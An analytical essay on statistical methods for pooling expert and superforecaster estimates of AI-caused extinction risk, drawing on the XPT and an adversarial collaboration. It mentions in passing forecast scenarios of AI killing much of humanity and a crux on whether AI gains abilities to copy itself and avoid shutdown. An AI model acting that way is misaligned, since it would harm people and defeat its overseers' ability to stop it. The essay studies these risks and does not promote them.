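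A separate question covered the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Someone who expects AI to kill billions but thinks remote communities would survive should give a high answer to that question and a low one to the extinction question. Several teams argued that such communities would survive, because hunting down isolated people would be difficult and AI systems would have little reason to do it.

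Karger and colleagues found that, despite months of debate, neither superforecasters nor experts materially moved the other side. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not soon be proved wrong. After so much debate, the remaining disagreement probably came largely from how participants weighed the same arguments, which weakens the case for extremizing the XPT answers.

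### The case for medians

The 2030 forecasts support the decision by Hadshar and the Institute to report medians. The superforecasters' published median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one superforecaster's first answer was 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would add 0.25 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, which is about 2,500 times the median. The mean would then depend far more on that one forecast than on the other 87.

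The median was useful here too because careless answers have little effect on it. Some participants later complained about teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions that have since resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Taking the median substantially improved accuracy on these questions. This is a good reason to pool forecasts rather than trust one participant, but a weaker reason to prefer the median to other pooling rules. None of the resolved questions involved a disagreement between one in a hundred and one in a hundred billion.

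Medians can still be fragile when the answers near the middle are far apart. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 who answered. Among the 78 who also replied to the later survey, the median of the same forecasts was 0.225%. Losing ten people can move the median by at most five places in the ranking, but that was enough to cut the estimate by about 40%. For the AI experts, going from 29 people to 21 lowered the median from 3% to 2%. These published figures suggest that the second digit of an XPT median means very little.

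### From annual risk to risk by 2100

If R is a person's probability of extinction between the start of 2023 and the end of 2100, a period of 78 years, Grilo calculated the annual risk r as:

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/78)

An answer of 1% converts to an annual risk of 1 − 0.99^(1/78), or 0.0129%. The annual figures are best read as a change of units, because the formula spreads the risk evenly over the period, which does not match what participants believed. Spread evenly, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.039% by 2030, nearly 400 times the median they gave for that date.

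To go back to the risk by 2100, reverse the formula:

R = 1 − (1 − r)^78

This recovers a single answer exactly. It also works for percentiles, because converting the answers does not change their order. The next table leaves out the zeros.

| Position among the 156 nonzero answers | Annual risk (recomputed from individual answers) | Risk by 2100 (approximated from the annual figure) |
|---|---|---|
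| Lowest | 0.0000000000128% | 0.000000001% |
| 5th percentile | 0.00000121% | 0.000094% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

The lowest nonzero answer was one in a hundred billion, and the 5th percentile was about one in a million. The low answers are much more spread out than the high ones. The median annual risk is about 10,700 times the 5th percentile, while the 95th percentile is 46 times the median.

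Because of this lopsidedness, the log-odds pool is lower than the median. Its annual value is 0.00548%, and the conversion gives:

1 − (1 − 0.0000548)^78 = 1 − 0.99573 = 0.43%

This slightly understates the pool of the original answers. For small risks, the odds over 78 years are almost exactly 78 times the annual odds, so pooling before converting gives nearly the same result. For large risks, multiplying the annual odds by 78 gives too low a figure. The person who answered 92% gave odds of 11.5, but 78 times that person's annual odds is only about 2.6.

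The published mean is enough to estimate the correction. Let x = −ln(1 − R) for each person. Multiplying that person's annual odds by 78 gives whole-period log-odds that are too low by roughly x/2. The average x is about 78 × 0.00120, or 0.094, so the pooled log-odds need to rise by about 0.05, which brings the pool to about 0.45%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is about 0.41% over the whole period, although it equals the log-odds pool to three digits on the annual scale.

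The arithmetic mean is harder to convert. Take one person who answered 1% and another who answered 92%. Their mean is 46.5%. Their annual risks are 0.0129% and 3.19%, which average 1.60%, and putting 1.60% through the formula gives about 72%. The result is too high because a constant annual risk does less and less additional harm as it grows: a world can go extinct only once, so the 78-year risk can't rise in proportion to the annual one. Converting an average annual risk therefore gives an upper limit on the average 78-year risk. For Grilo's mean of 0.120%, the limit is:

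1 − (1 − 0.00120)^78 = 8.9%

His percentiles narrow the range. The mean is highest if people within each band of answers agree as closely as the percentiles allow. Putting the top 5% of people at 37%, the next 45% at 13.6%, the 45% below them at 1% and the last 5% near zero keeps the annual mean at 0.120%, and gives:

0.05 × 37% + 0.45 × 13.6% + 0.45 × 1% = 8.4%

The mean is lowest if a few people account for as much of the annual risk as possible. About two-thirds of the top 5% would be at 92% and the rest of that group at 37%, the next 45% of people would be at 1%, and the lower half would be near zero. That arrangement has a mean of about 4.1%. Neither arrangement is likely to match the real answers, so the true mean is probably well inside the range. The exact mean can be calculated from the individual answers. In August 2025, Grilo added statistics on the total risk to 2100 to his spreadsheet.

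| Rule, zeros excluded | Annual risk (recomputed from individual answers) | Risk by 2100 (approximated from published summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 4.1% to 8.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.00548% | 0.43%, or 0.45% after the correction |

Converting to annual risk also exaggerates the gap between the rules. The gap between the mean and the log-odds pool is 22-fold on the annual scale but between 9-fold and 19-fold over the whole period, because the conversion gives more weight to the highest answers. Someone who said 92% counts for 92 times as much as someone who said 1% in an average of the original answers, but about 248 times as much in an average of annual risks. An analyst who wants the arithmetic mean of participants' answers should therefore average the original answers and convert to annual risk afterwards, if at all.

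### Putting the zeros back

Grilo was right not to take the seven zeros literally, but that is a poor reason to drop the people who gave them. Those seven were among the most confident that AI will not cause extinction, so removing them raises the estimate. Grilo dropped nobody at the high end to offset this, since the highest answer was 92%. Six of the seven were superforecasters, so the exclusion also tilts the pool slightly towards the experts.

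If L is the pooled log-odds of the 156 nonzero answers and F is the log-odds of the floor that replaces each zero, the new pool has log-odds:

L′ = (156L + 7F)/163

The simple conversion gives 0.43%, or L = −5.45. A floor of one in a million has F = −13.82, so L′ = −5.81, or 0.30%. Results for other floors follow, all approximated from published summaries.

| Floor for the seven zeros | Log-odds pool | Change from excluding them |
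|---|---|---|
| Zeros excluded | 0.43% | |
| One in ten thousand | 0.36% | −15% |
| One in a million | 0.30% | −30% |
| One in a billion | 0.22% | −48% |
| One in a hundred billion (10⁻¹¹) | 0.18% | −57% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.12% | −71% |

Starting from the corrected value of 0.45% raises the result for one in a million to 0.31% and the result for one in a hundred billion to 0.19%.

Two of these floors have some support in the data. One in a million is close to the 5th percentile of the nonzero answers, so it treats the seven people who wrote zero as ordinary members of the most optimistic group. One in a hundred billion is the lowest nonzero answer anyone gave, and it suits an analyst who thinks that people who wrote zero meant a probability at least that small. A range of 0.18% to 0.30% seems to represent the log-odds pool more fairly than 0.43%. There is little reason to use a floor far below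 the lowest nonzero answer, though the formula allows it.

Some evidence suggests that people struggle to tell such small probabilities apart. When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and one in 15 million in a version that asked for odds, a factor of about 750,000. Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities, so the format probably affects them less, but even a modest effect on their lowest answers would matter to the log-odds pool.

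Restoring the zeros hardly changes the results of the other two rules. The range for the arithmetic mean shifts from 4.1–8.4% to about 3.9–8.1%, whichever floor in the table the analyst uses. The median moves from halfway between the 78th and 79th nonzero answers, counting from the bottom, to the 75th nonzero answer. Any floor below the middle of the distribution gives the same median. People like round numbers, and Grilo's annual median matches an answer of exactly 1%, so several participants near the middle may well have answered 1%. If enough of them did, the median's value stays the same.

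### Whether the forecaster matters more than the rule

Grilo thinks the forecaster matters more than the pooling rule because the annual risk at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the risk at the 5th, while his highest and lowest pooled estimates differ by a factor of only 22. Both ratios exclude forecasts of zero. Including them would make the first ratio larger, because the 5th percentile would fall to about the second-lowest nonzero forecast.

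The comparison is sound if the alternative to pooling is to pick one person and believe them. Few readers do that, and fewer still would deliberately pick the person at the 5th percentile. A more realistic choice is between groups. The published medians for 2100 are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, a ratio of about eight. Moving from the log-odds pool to the arithmetic mean multiplies the estimate by 9 to 19, so on this comparison the rule matters at least as much as the group. Moving from the log-odds pool to the median slightly more than doubles the estimate, so the choice of group matters more than the choice of rule only for readers who have already ruled out the arithmetic mean.

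The rule also determines which individuals have the most influence. Removing the person who answered 92% lowers the mean annual risk from 0.120% to 0.100%, but lowers the log-odds pool only from 0.43% to 0.41%. Removing one person who answered one in a hundred billion raises the mean by less than 1%, but raises the log-odds pool from 0.43% to 0.48%. Choosing a rule is therefore hard to separate from choosing which forecasters to trust, because the arithmetic mean in effect relies on the most worried participants and the log-odds pool relies heavily on the least worried.

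### AI compared with other causes of extinction

The XPT answers only partly support the idea that distortion from the pooling rule cancels out when risks are compared with each other, which would make comparisons more reliable than the absolute figures. The next table gives annual risks that Grilo recomputed from individual answers, excluding zeros.

| Rule | Any cause | AI | Nuclear weapons | Natural causes other than disease |
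|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.165% | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 0.00840% |
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 0.0000641% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.0136% | 0.00548% | 0.000937% | 0.0000469% |

AI ranks first, nuclear weapons second and natural causes last under all three rules. The extinction risk from AI is about six times the risk from nuclear weapons under both the mean and the log-odds pool, and ten times under the median. The ratio of AI risk to natural risk varies much more, from 14 under the mean to 117 under the log-odds pool and about 200 under the median. A few participants gave natural extinction a fairly high probability, which greatly raises the mean for natural risk.

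AI's share of total extinction risk also depends on the pooling rule. It is 73% under the mean, 45% under the median and 40% under the log-odds pool. The claim that the tournament's participants attributed most extinction risk to AI is therefore true under the mean but false under the other two rules.

Part of the reason is that only the arithmetic mean keeps sums intact. The mean risks from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 90% of the mean risk of extinction from any cause. With medians or log-odds pooling, they add up to only about half of the total. The later survey makes it unlikely that the missing half is risk from engineered diseases, which the organisers left out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The superforecasters' published medians by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for diseases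 and 0.0043% for other natural causes. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of the same group's median of 1% for extinction from any cause. Participants may have had further causes in mind, but the use of medians could also explain the gap. For dividing a total extinction risk among its causes, it is better to use arithmetic means or to work out each person's shares before pooling them.

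## Weighting groups equally or individuals equally

The one-pool figures for the XPT give superforecasters about three times the weight of AI experts because more of them answered. If the groups are weighted equally instead, the pooled estimate of AI extinction by 2100, calculated from the published medians for the two groups, is about two-thirds higher.

### Pooling within groups, then across them

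In a two-level pool, the analyst first combines the answers within each group, then combines the groups' results. With K groups and equal weight at both steps, each member of group k, which has nₖ members, gets the weight

w = 1/(K × nₖ)

Weighting individuals equally gives each of N people 1/N of the total weight, so with 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, everyone gets 1/117. Weighting the two groups equally gives each group half the weight, so each superforecaster gets 1/176 and each AI expert gets 1/58. One AI expert then counts about as much as three superforecasters.

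For the arithmetic mean and the log-odds pool, the two steps give the same result as a single weighted pool with these weights. For the median, however, the results can differ. With two groups, the median of the group medians is their midpoint, which may not be the weighted median of all the individuals. That weighted median must lie between the two groups' own medians, 0.38% and 3%, but calculating it requires the individual answers.

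### The published medians

Hadshar gives a median for each group at each of three deadlines. For 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to log-odds of −5.57 and the AI experts' 3% to −3.48. Weighting by headcount gives:

(88 × −5.57 + 29 × −3.48)/117 = −5.05, or 0.64%

Weighting the groups equally gives:

(−5.57 − 3.48)/2 = −4.52, or 1.07%

The arithmetic mean of the same two medians is 1.03% when individuals are weighted equally and 1.69% when groups are weighted equally. In the next table, the group medians are published figures, and the pooled figures are approximations calculated from them.

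| Deadline | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Log-odds pool, headcount | Log-odds pool, equal groups | Arithmetic mean, headcount | Arithmetic mean, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.00037% | 0.0014% | 0.0050% | 0.010% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.073% | 0.18% | 0.30% | 0.57% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.64% | 1.07% | 1.03% | 1.69% |

For 2100, switching from equal weight per person to equal weight per group changes the estimate by almost as much as switching from averaging probabilities to averaging log-odds, but in the opposite direction. Averaging probabilities with equal weight per person and averaging log-odds with equal weight per group therefore both give "about 1%".

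The weights matter more for earlier deadlines, where the ratio between the groups' estimates is larger. Weighting the groups equally raises the AI experts' share of the weight from 25% to 50%, which can at most roughly double the arithmetic mean. The log-odds pool has no such limit, because the same change multiplies its odds by about the fourth root of the ratio between the two groups' odds. That ratio is about 8 for 2100 and 200 for 2030, so the pooled odds grow by a factor of 1.7 for 2100 and 3.8 for 2030.

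Pooling the two groups' medians only approximates pooling the individual answers, and the approximation is probably poor for the arithmetic mean. Suppose the AI experts' answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 100%. Their median would be 3.2%, close to the published median, but their mean would be 14.5%. The equal-weight mean of the two groups would then be at least 7.2%, even if every superforecaster had answered zero. The mean of the two medians, 1.69%, leaves out nearly all the disagreement within each group, which is also why the choice of formula seems to matter much less here than it did for the individual answers.

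The log-odds pool of the medians probably errs in the other direction, since Grilo's log-odds pool of all individual answers was less than half their median. An analyst can avoid both errors by applying each rule to the individual answers within each group, then combining the group results.

Such an analyst would also have to choose a value to replace the zeros again. Weighting the groups equally makes the result slightly less sensitive to that choice, because six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, whose individual weights shrink. Replacing those six with one in a hundred billion, rather than one in a million, divides the pooled odds by 1.8 under headcount weighting and by 1.5 under equal groups. If the seventh zero came from an AI expert and is replaced the same way, the factors become 2.0 and 1.8. The equal-groups factor rises more because each expert carries more weight under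 that rule.

### Adding the other experts

Grilo's data also include 46 answers from experts who do not specialise in AI, which Hadshar's medians leave out. The next table shows the pooled estimates with these experts added as a third group, for several assumed medians. All pooled figures are approximations for 2100.

| Assumed median of the other experts | Log-odds pool, headcount | Log-odds pool, three equal groups | Arithmetic mean, headcount | Arithmetic mean, three equal groups |
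|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.76% | 0.85% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.72% | 1.05% | 1.02% | 1.46% |
| 3% | 0.99% | 1.52% | 1.59% | 2.13% |
| 10% | 1.41% | 2.30% | 3.56% | 4.46% |

When groups are weighted equally, adding a third group raises the log-odds pool only if that group's median is above 1.07%, the pooled value before it joined. For the arithmetic mean, the threshold is 1.69%. Whatever its members answer, adding the group reduces the superforecasters' share of the weight from a half to a third.

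These 46 people do not obviously need their own group. An analyst could merge them with the AI experts, leaving two groups, superforecasters and experts of all kinds. If the 46 have a median of 1%, the log-odds pool is then 0.76%, compared with 1.05% for three groups. Both calculations weight groups equally and use the same people's answers.

### Recruitment and group boundaries

The main objection to headcount weighting is that a group's size is a poor guide to how much the group knows. According to the Institute's full report, the organisers looked for experts by contacting research laboratories, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers chose 80. With a different budget or a better mailing list, the proportions of experts and superforecasters could have been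 quite different. If the organisers had found 880 superforecasters with the same median, the headcount log-odds pool would have been 0.41% instead of 0.64%, while the equal-group figure would have stayed at 1.07%.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The reader suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual exercise were more open to unorthodox beliefs, and therefore more likely to take extinction seriously. Nobody has tested this explanation on the participants. If it is right, weighting the groups equally would make this bias worse by giving more influence to the experts who stayed.

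Another weakness of equal group weights is that the pooled estimate depends on how analysts draw the group boundaries. In the XPT, two analysts sorted the expert applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, but they could have sorted people in other ways. Suppose an analyst keeps every forecast the same but splits the AI experts into those at universities and those at companies, and both halves have a median of 3%. With three groups instead of two, the AI experts' combined weight rises from a half to two-thirds, and the log-odds pool rises from 1.07% to 1.52%. If the analyst instead splits the superforecasters into two groups, each with a median of 0.38%, the pool falls from 1.07% to 0.76%.

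When groups are weighted equally, an analyst who keeps splitting one of two groups can push the result as close as they like to that group's view, because m pieces get m/(m + 1) of the weight. Splitting has no effect when individuals are weighted equally, because the number of people stays the same. But anyone who controls the invitations can then shift the result by recruiting more people from one side, which would not affect equally weighted groups as long as the newcomers resemble the existing members. The best protection against splitting is probably to fix the group boundaries before looking at the answers and to publish the result under at least one other division.

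One such division would be by involvement in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken an interest in existential risk. About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. If the 42% also holds for the AI experts, people who had attended one get about 17% of the weight when individuals count equally and about 26% when superforecasters and AI experts count equally as groups. An analyst who thinks this shared background explains much of the disagreement might prefer to group forecasters by it.

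That would not show that the background biased anyone, because people who work on a risk tend to go to meetings with others who do. According to the full report, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Meetup attendance may partly reflect time spent on the subject, and that time is a reason to take someone's forecast seriously.

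Knowledge of AI may explain less of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters than the label "AI expert" suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Nuclear experts' median estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists may know something in both cases that superforecasters miss, or people who expect a particular disaster may be more likely to specialise in it. Only the first explanation supports giving experts more weight than their share of the participants.

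### When members of a group share their errors

There is a better argument for weighting groups than fairness between them. People in the same group often read the same things and talk to each other, so they may make the same mistakes, and adding more of them does not cancel a mistake they all make. Suppose each person's log-odds equal the correct value, plus an error shared by the whole group, plus a personal error. Let ρ be the fraction of the total error variance that comes from the shared part. A group of n people is then as informative as

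n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are unrelated. If the groups' shared errors are unrelated to each other and equally large on average, the most precise pool weights each group in proportion to this number. The next table applies it to the XPT medians for 2100.

| ρ | Effective number of superforecasters | Effective number of AI experts | AI experts' share of the weight | Log-odds pool (approximated) |
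|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 29 | 25% | 0.64% |
| 0.01 | 47 | 23 | 33% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 46% | 0.98% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.07% |

The right weighting moves from headcount, when people in a group share no errors, to equal weight for each group, when they share all of them. Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between members' errors moves the result most of the way to equal weighting, because the extra people in the group of 88 make its average only slightly more accurate.

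The XPT data are compatible with a ρ near 0.1. The two medians are 2.1 apart in log-odds, which squares to 4.4. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the individual answers are about 13 apart, which would imply a standard deviation of about 4 if the answers followed a bell curve. With personal errors of that size and no shared errors, the squared gap would average only about 0.7. Attributing the excess to shared errors gives each group a shared variance of about 1.8, roughly a tenth of the total. This estimate is crude, because two groups are far too few to measure ρ well and the answers do not follow a bell curve. But it suggests that weighting by headcount assumes more independence than the data support.

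In its follow-up on the questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Their equal accuracy gives no reason to discount either group. The shared underestimate is a bigger problem, because it remains however the two groups are weighted.

### Two groups chosen because they disagree

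In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. The project was smaller than the XPT, and the institute chose participants for their beliefs rather than for their skills or knowledge, as the XPT's organisers had. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it would.

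The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

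This project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Although this is broader than the XPT's definition of extinction, the sceptics' final median was 0.12%, lower than the 0.38% of the XPT's superforecasters. The concerned group's median was 20%, far above the 3% of the XPT's AI experts. The project's groups were further apart than the XPT's because it recruited people for their disagreement.

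The medians in the next table are published, and the other figures are approximations from them.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |
| Arithmetic mean of the medians | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Log-odds pool of the medians | 1.79% | 1.70% |

The gap shrank by 20% when measured in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The scale also changes each group's share of the movement. In percentage points, the concerned group made 99.6% of it, and the sceptics, who moved by only 0.02 points, could easily seem not to have moved at all. In log-odds, the sceptics made almost two-fifths of it, because going from 0.10% to 0.12% raises the odds by a fifth.

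Even the smaller of these figures may overstate how far the two sides persuaded each other, because many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they heard during the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants in adversarial collaborations often change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The Institute's researchers later published a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle about the limits of the method.

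The two sides seemed to understand each other, and each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

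Another informative crux for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is mostly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that people in one camp do not form their views independently, and in that case weighting individuals equally gives the larger camp too much influence.

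Weighting individuals equally and weighting groups equally amount to the same thing in this project, because each camp had eleven members. The midpoint between the camps is still not an estimate of anything, because the organisers picked people from two ends of a range of opinion and left out those in between. Both the arithmetic mean and the log-odds pool depend on whom they invited. If they had recruited more extreme sceptics, with a median of 0.01%, the log-odds pool of the final medians would have been 0.50% instead of 1.70%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 10%. If they had recruited a concerned group with a median of 50%, the mean would have been 25% and the log-odds pool 3.4%.

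The arithmetic mean, about 10%, is still the right estimate for a reader who thinks that exactly one camp is right and gives each an even chance. Few readers would have exactly that belief, however, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If w is the chance that the concerned camp is right, the estimate is:

20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w)

A reader who gives the concerned camp a 10% chance of being right gets a pooled estimate of 2.1%, and one who gives it a 1% chance gets 0.32%. The collaboration provides the two medians, but the reader has to choose the weight, w.

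The log-odds pool of 1.70% is harder to interpret because the disagreement does not look like noise. The Institute traced much of it to differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Averaging the answers does not give a reason to hold a view halfway between these two.

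The camps also disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it would. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years that included very low human well-being and the loss of half the population. The arithmetic mean and the log-odds pool are both 35%, so the choice of rule hardly matters here.

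A midpoint between two groups' forecasts can be far from both. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The midpoint is about 2248, roughly two centuries from either group's median.

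## Weighting forecasters by accuracy and by predicting others' answers

Headcount weights and equal group weights both ignore how good the forecasters are. Analysts can instead give more weight to forecasters with better scores, but the result then depends on which score they use. With equal group weights, the medians of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts pool to 1.07% for AI extinction by 2100. Keeping only the people who best predicted other participants' answers cuts this to about 0.15%, while weighting the two groups by their record on AI progress can raise it to nearly 3%. Weighting by general accuracy on short-run questions barely changes it. The pooled figures here and below are approximations from published group medians.

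### How a score becomes a weight

The crudest method is to give the top m scorers a weight of 1/m each and drop everyone else. This requires only a ranking, but the person just below the cutoff gets no weight, even though luck may have separated them from the person just above it.

Weights can also fall gradually as errors grow. If Eᵢ is person i's average squared error, one such weight is

wᵢ = (1/Eᵢ)/(1/E₁ + … + 1/Eₙ)

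Two forecasters with average squared errors of 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. These weights give the most precise average when the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are unrelated to each other.

Likelihood weights come from Bayes' rule and treat each weight as the probability that a forecaster has the right model. Person i starts with a weight aᵢ. Each time a question resolves, the analyst multiplies that weight by qᵢⱼ, the probability the person gave to what actually happened on question j:

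wᵢ ∝ aᵢ × qᵢ₁ × qᵢ₂ × … × qᵢₖ

The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weights can quickly become very unequal. If one person gives a 60% probability to the actual outcome of each of ten questions and another gives 40%, the ratio of their weights is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, though the first person was not much more accurate on any single question. Bayes' rule justifies using these weights in an arithmetic mean but not in a log-odds pool.

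All three methods reduce the effective number of people in the pool. Keeping a fifth of a group multiplies the random error in its average by about √5, or 2.2, so the scores must be informative enough about the question to offset this increase.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring long-range forecasts against other people's judgment:

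1. Recruit forecasters with strong records.
2. Divide them into two groups that work independently.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. Pay people more the closer they come, with the reward falling as the squared distance grows.

The idea is that if the people in the other group will research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it carefully too. In the paper's example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does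 the careful work, and everyone expects such work to lead to the same number, the only equilibrium left is 500 million.

For AI extinction, it is hard to accept that careful work leads everyone to the same number. XPT participants debated for months and still gave answers from zero to 92%. A more formal model in the same paper helps to show why this matters. It describes a forecaster who wants to be close to the truth, with strength α, and close to the average of the other forecasts, with strength π, which grows with the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average:

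f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average)/(α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, the two estimates match and she reports what she believes. If she thinks the others are too low by some amount, she lowers her answer by π/(α + π) times that amount. A larger prize therefore makes her copy more of what she thinks is their mistake.

Karger and colleagues list this among four ways the method can fail. People may also ignore information they think only they have, make little effort, or collude with a friend in the other group. The proposed remedies include keeping team membership anonymous, requiring visible contributions to discussion, and using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article should therefore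 use it.

For dates after 2030, the XPT instead asked participants to give their own forecasts and separately predict what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Karger and colleagues had recommended this pairing, which they called shadowing, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. It lets participants who think everyone else is complacent say so without losing points. But the reciprocal score then rewards only predictions of others' answers, so the equilibrium argument does not establish a direct incentive for participants to be accurate in their own extinction forecasts, which are the ones pooled. Using the scores as weights also assumes that people who are better at predicting others' answers are better at judging what will happen.

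### Evidence that the method works

The 2021 preprint includes an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 they forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and others competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group was told that the winners would be drawn at random.

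The researchers measured error in standard deviations of the control group's results, so lower numbers are better. The median error was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two rewarded groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, people rewarded for matching the panel did somewhat worse than those rewarded for accuracy, at −0.51 against −0.61 (p = 0.03).

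Over less than four weeks, and on questions with plenty of past data, people who tried to match skilled forecasters gave answers nearly as good as those of people who tried to match the truth. This supports reciprocal scoring as an incentive. It gives weaker support for using the scores as weights, because the experiment compared people under different incentives and did not test whether those who best predicted others' answers were also the best forecasters. Hadshar says there is evidence that the two skills go together over short periods, but it is unclear whether they do over long ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* advised treating such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies" and trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict outcomes that researchers can check.

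### The top fifth by reciprocal score

Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score, which comes to 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. For 2100 the medians are 0.088% and 0.24%. Their log-odds are −7.03 and −6.03, so the equal-group pool is:

(−7.03 − 6.03)/2 = −6.53, or 0.15%

| Deadline | Superforecasters: all, top fifth | AI experts: all, top fifth | Equal-group log-odds pool: all, top fifth |
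|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001%, 0.0001% | 0.02%, 0.0003% | 0.0014%, 0.00017% |
| 2050 | 0.03%, 0.002% | 1.1%, 0.08% | 0.18%, 0.013% |
| 2100 | 0.38%, 0.088% | 3%, 0.24% | 1.07%, 0.15% |

The pool for 2100 falls by a factor of seven, and the arithmetic mean of the two medians falls by a factor of ten, from 1.69% to 0.16%.

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in log-odds comes from narrowing the 29 AI experts to five. If the analyst selects the top superforecasters but keeps all 29 experts, the pool is 0.52%. The median of the five experts' answers is one person's answer, and if that person had said 1% instead of 0.24%, the pool would have been 0.30%, twice as high. Even if the five were a random sample of experts who are good at this task, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that the median of all such experts lay outside the range of the five answers.

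The top scorers were closer to everyone else on whether AI would cause a lesser catastrophe. The top fifths gave median probabilities of 1.82% and 3% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with 2.13% and 12% for the full groups. Using only the top fifths roughly halves the pooled estimate, from 5.2% to 2.3%. The top scorers differ from the full groups mostly in thinking that a catastrophe is less likely to leave almost no survivors.

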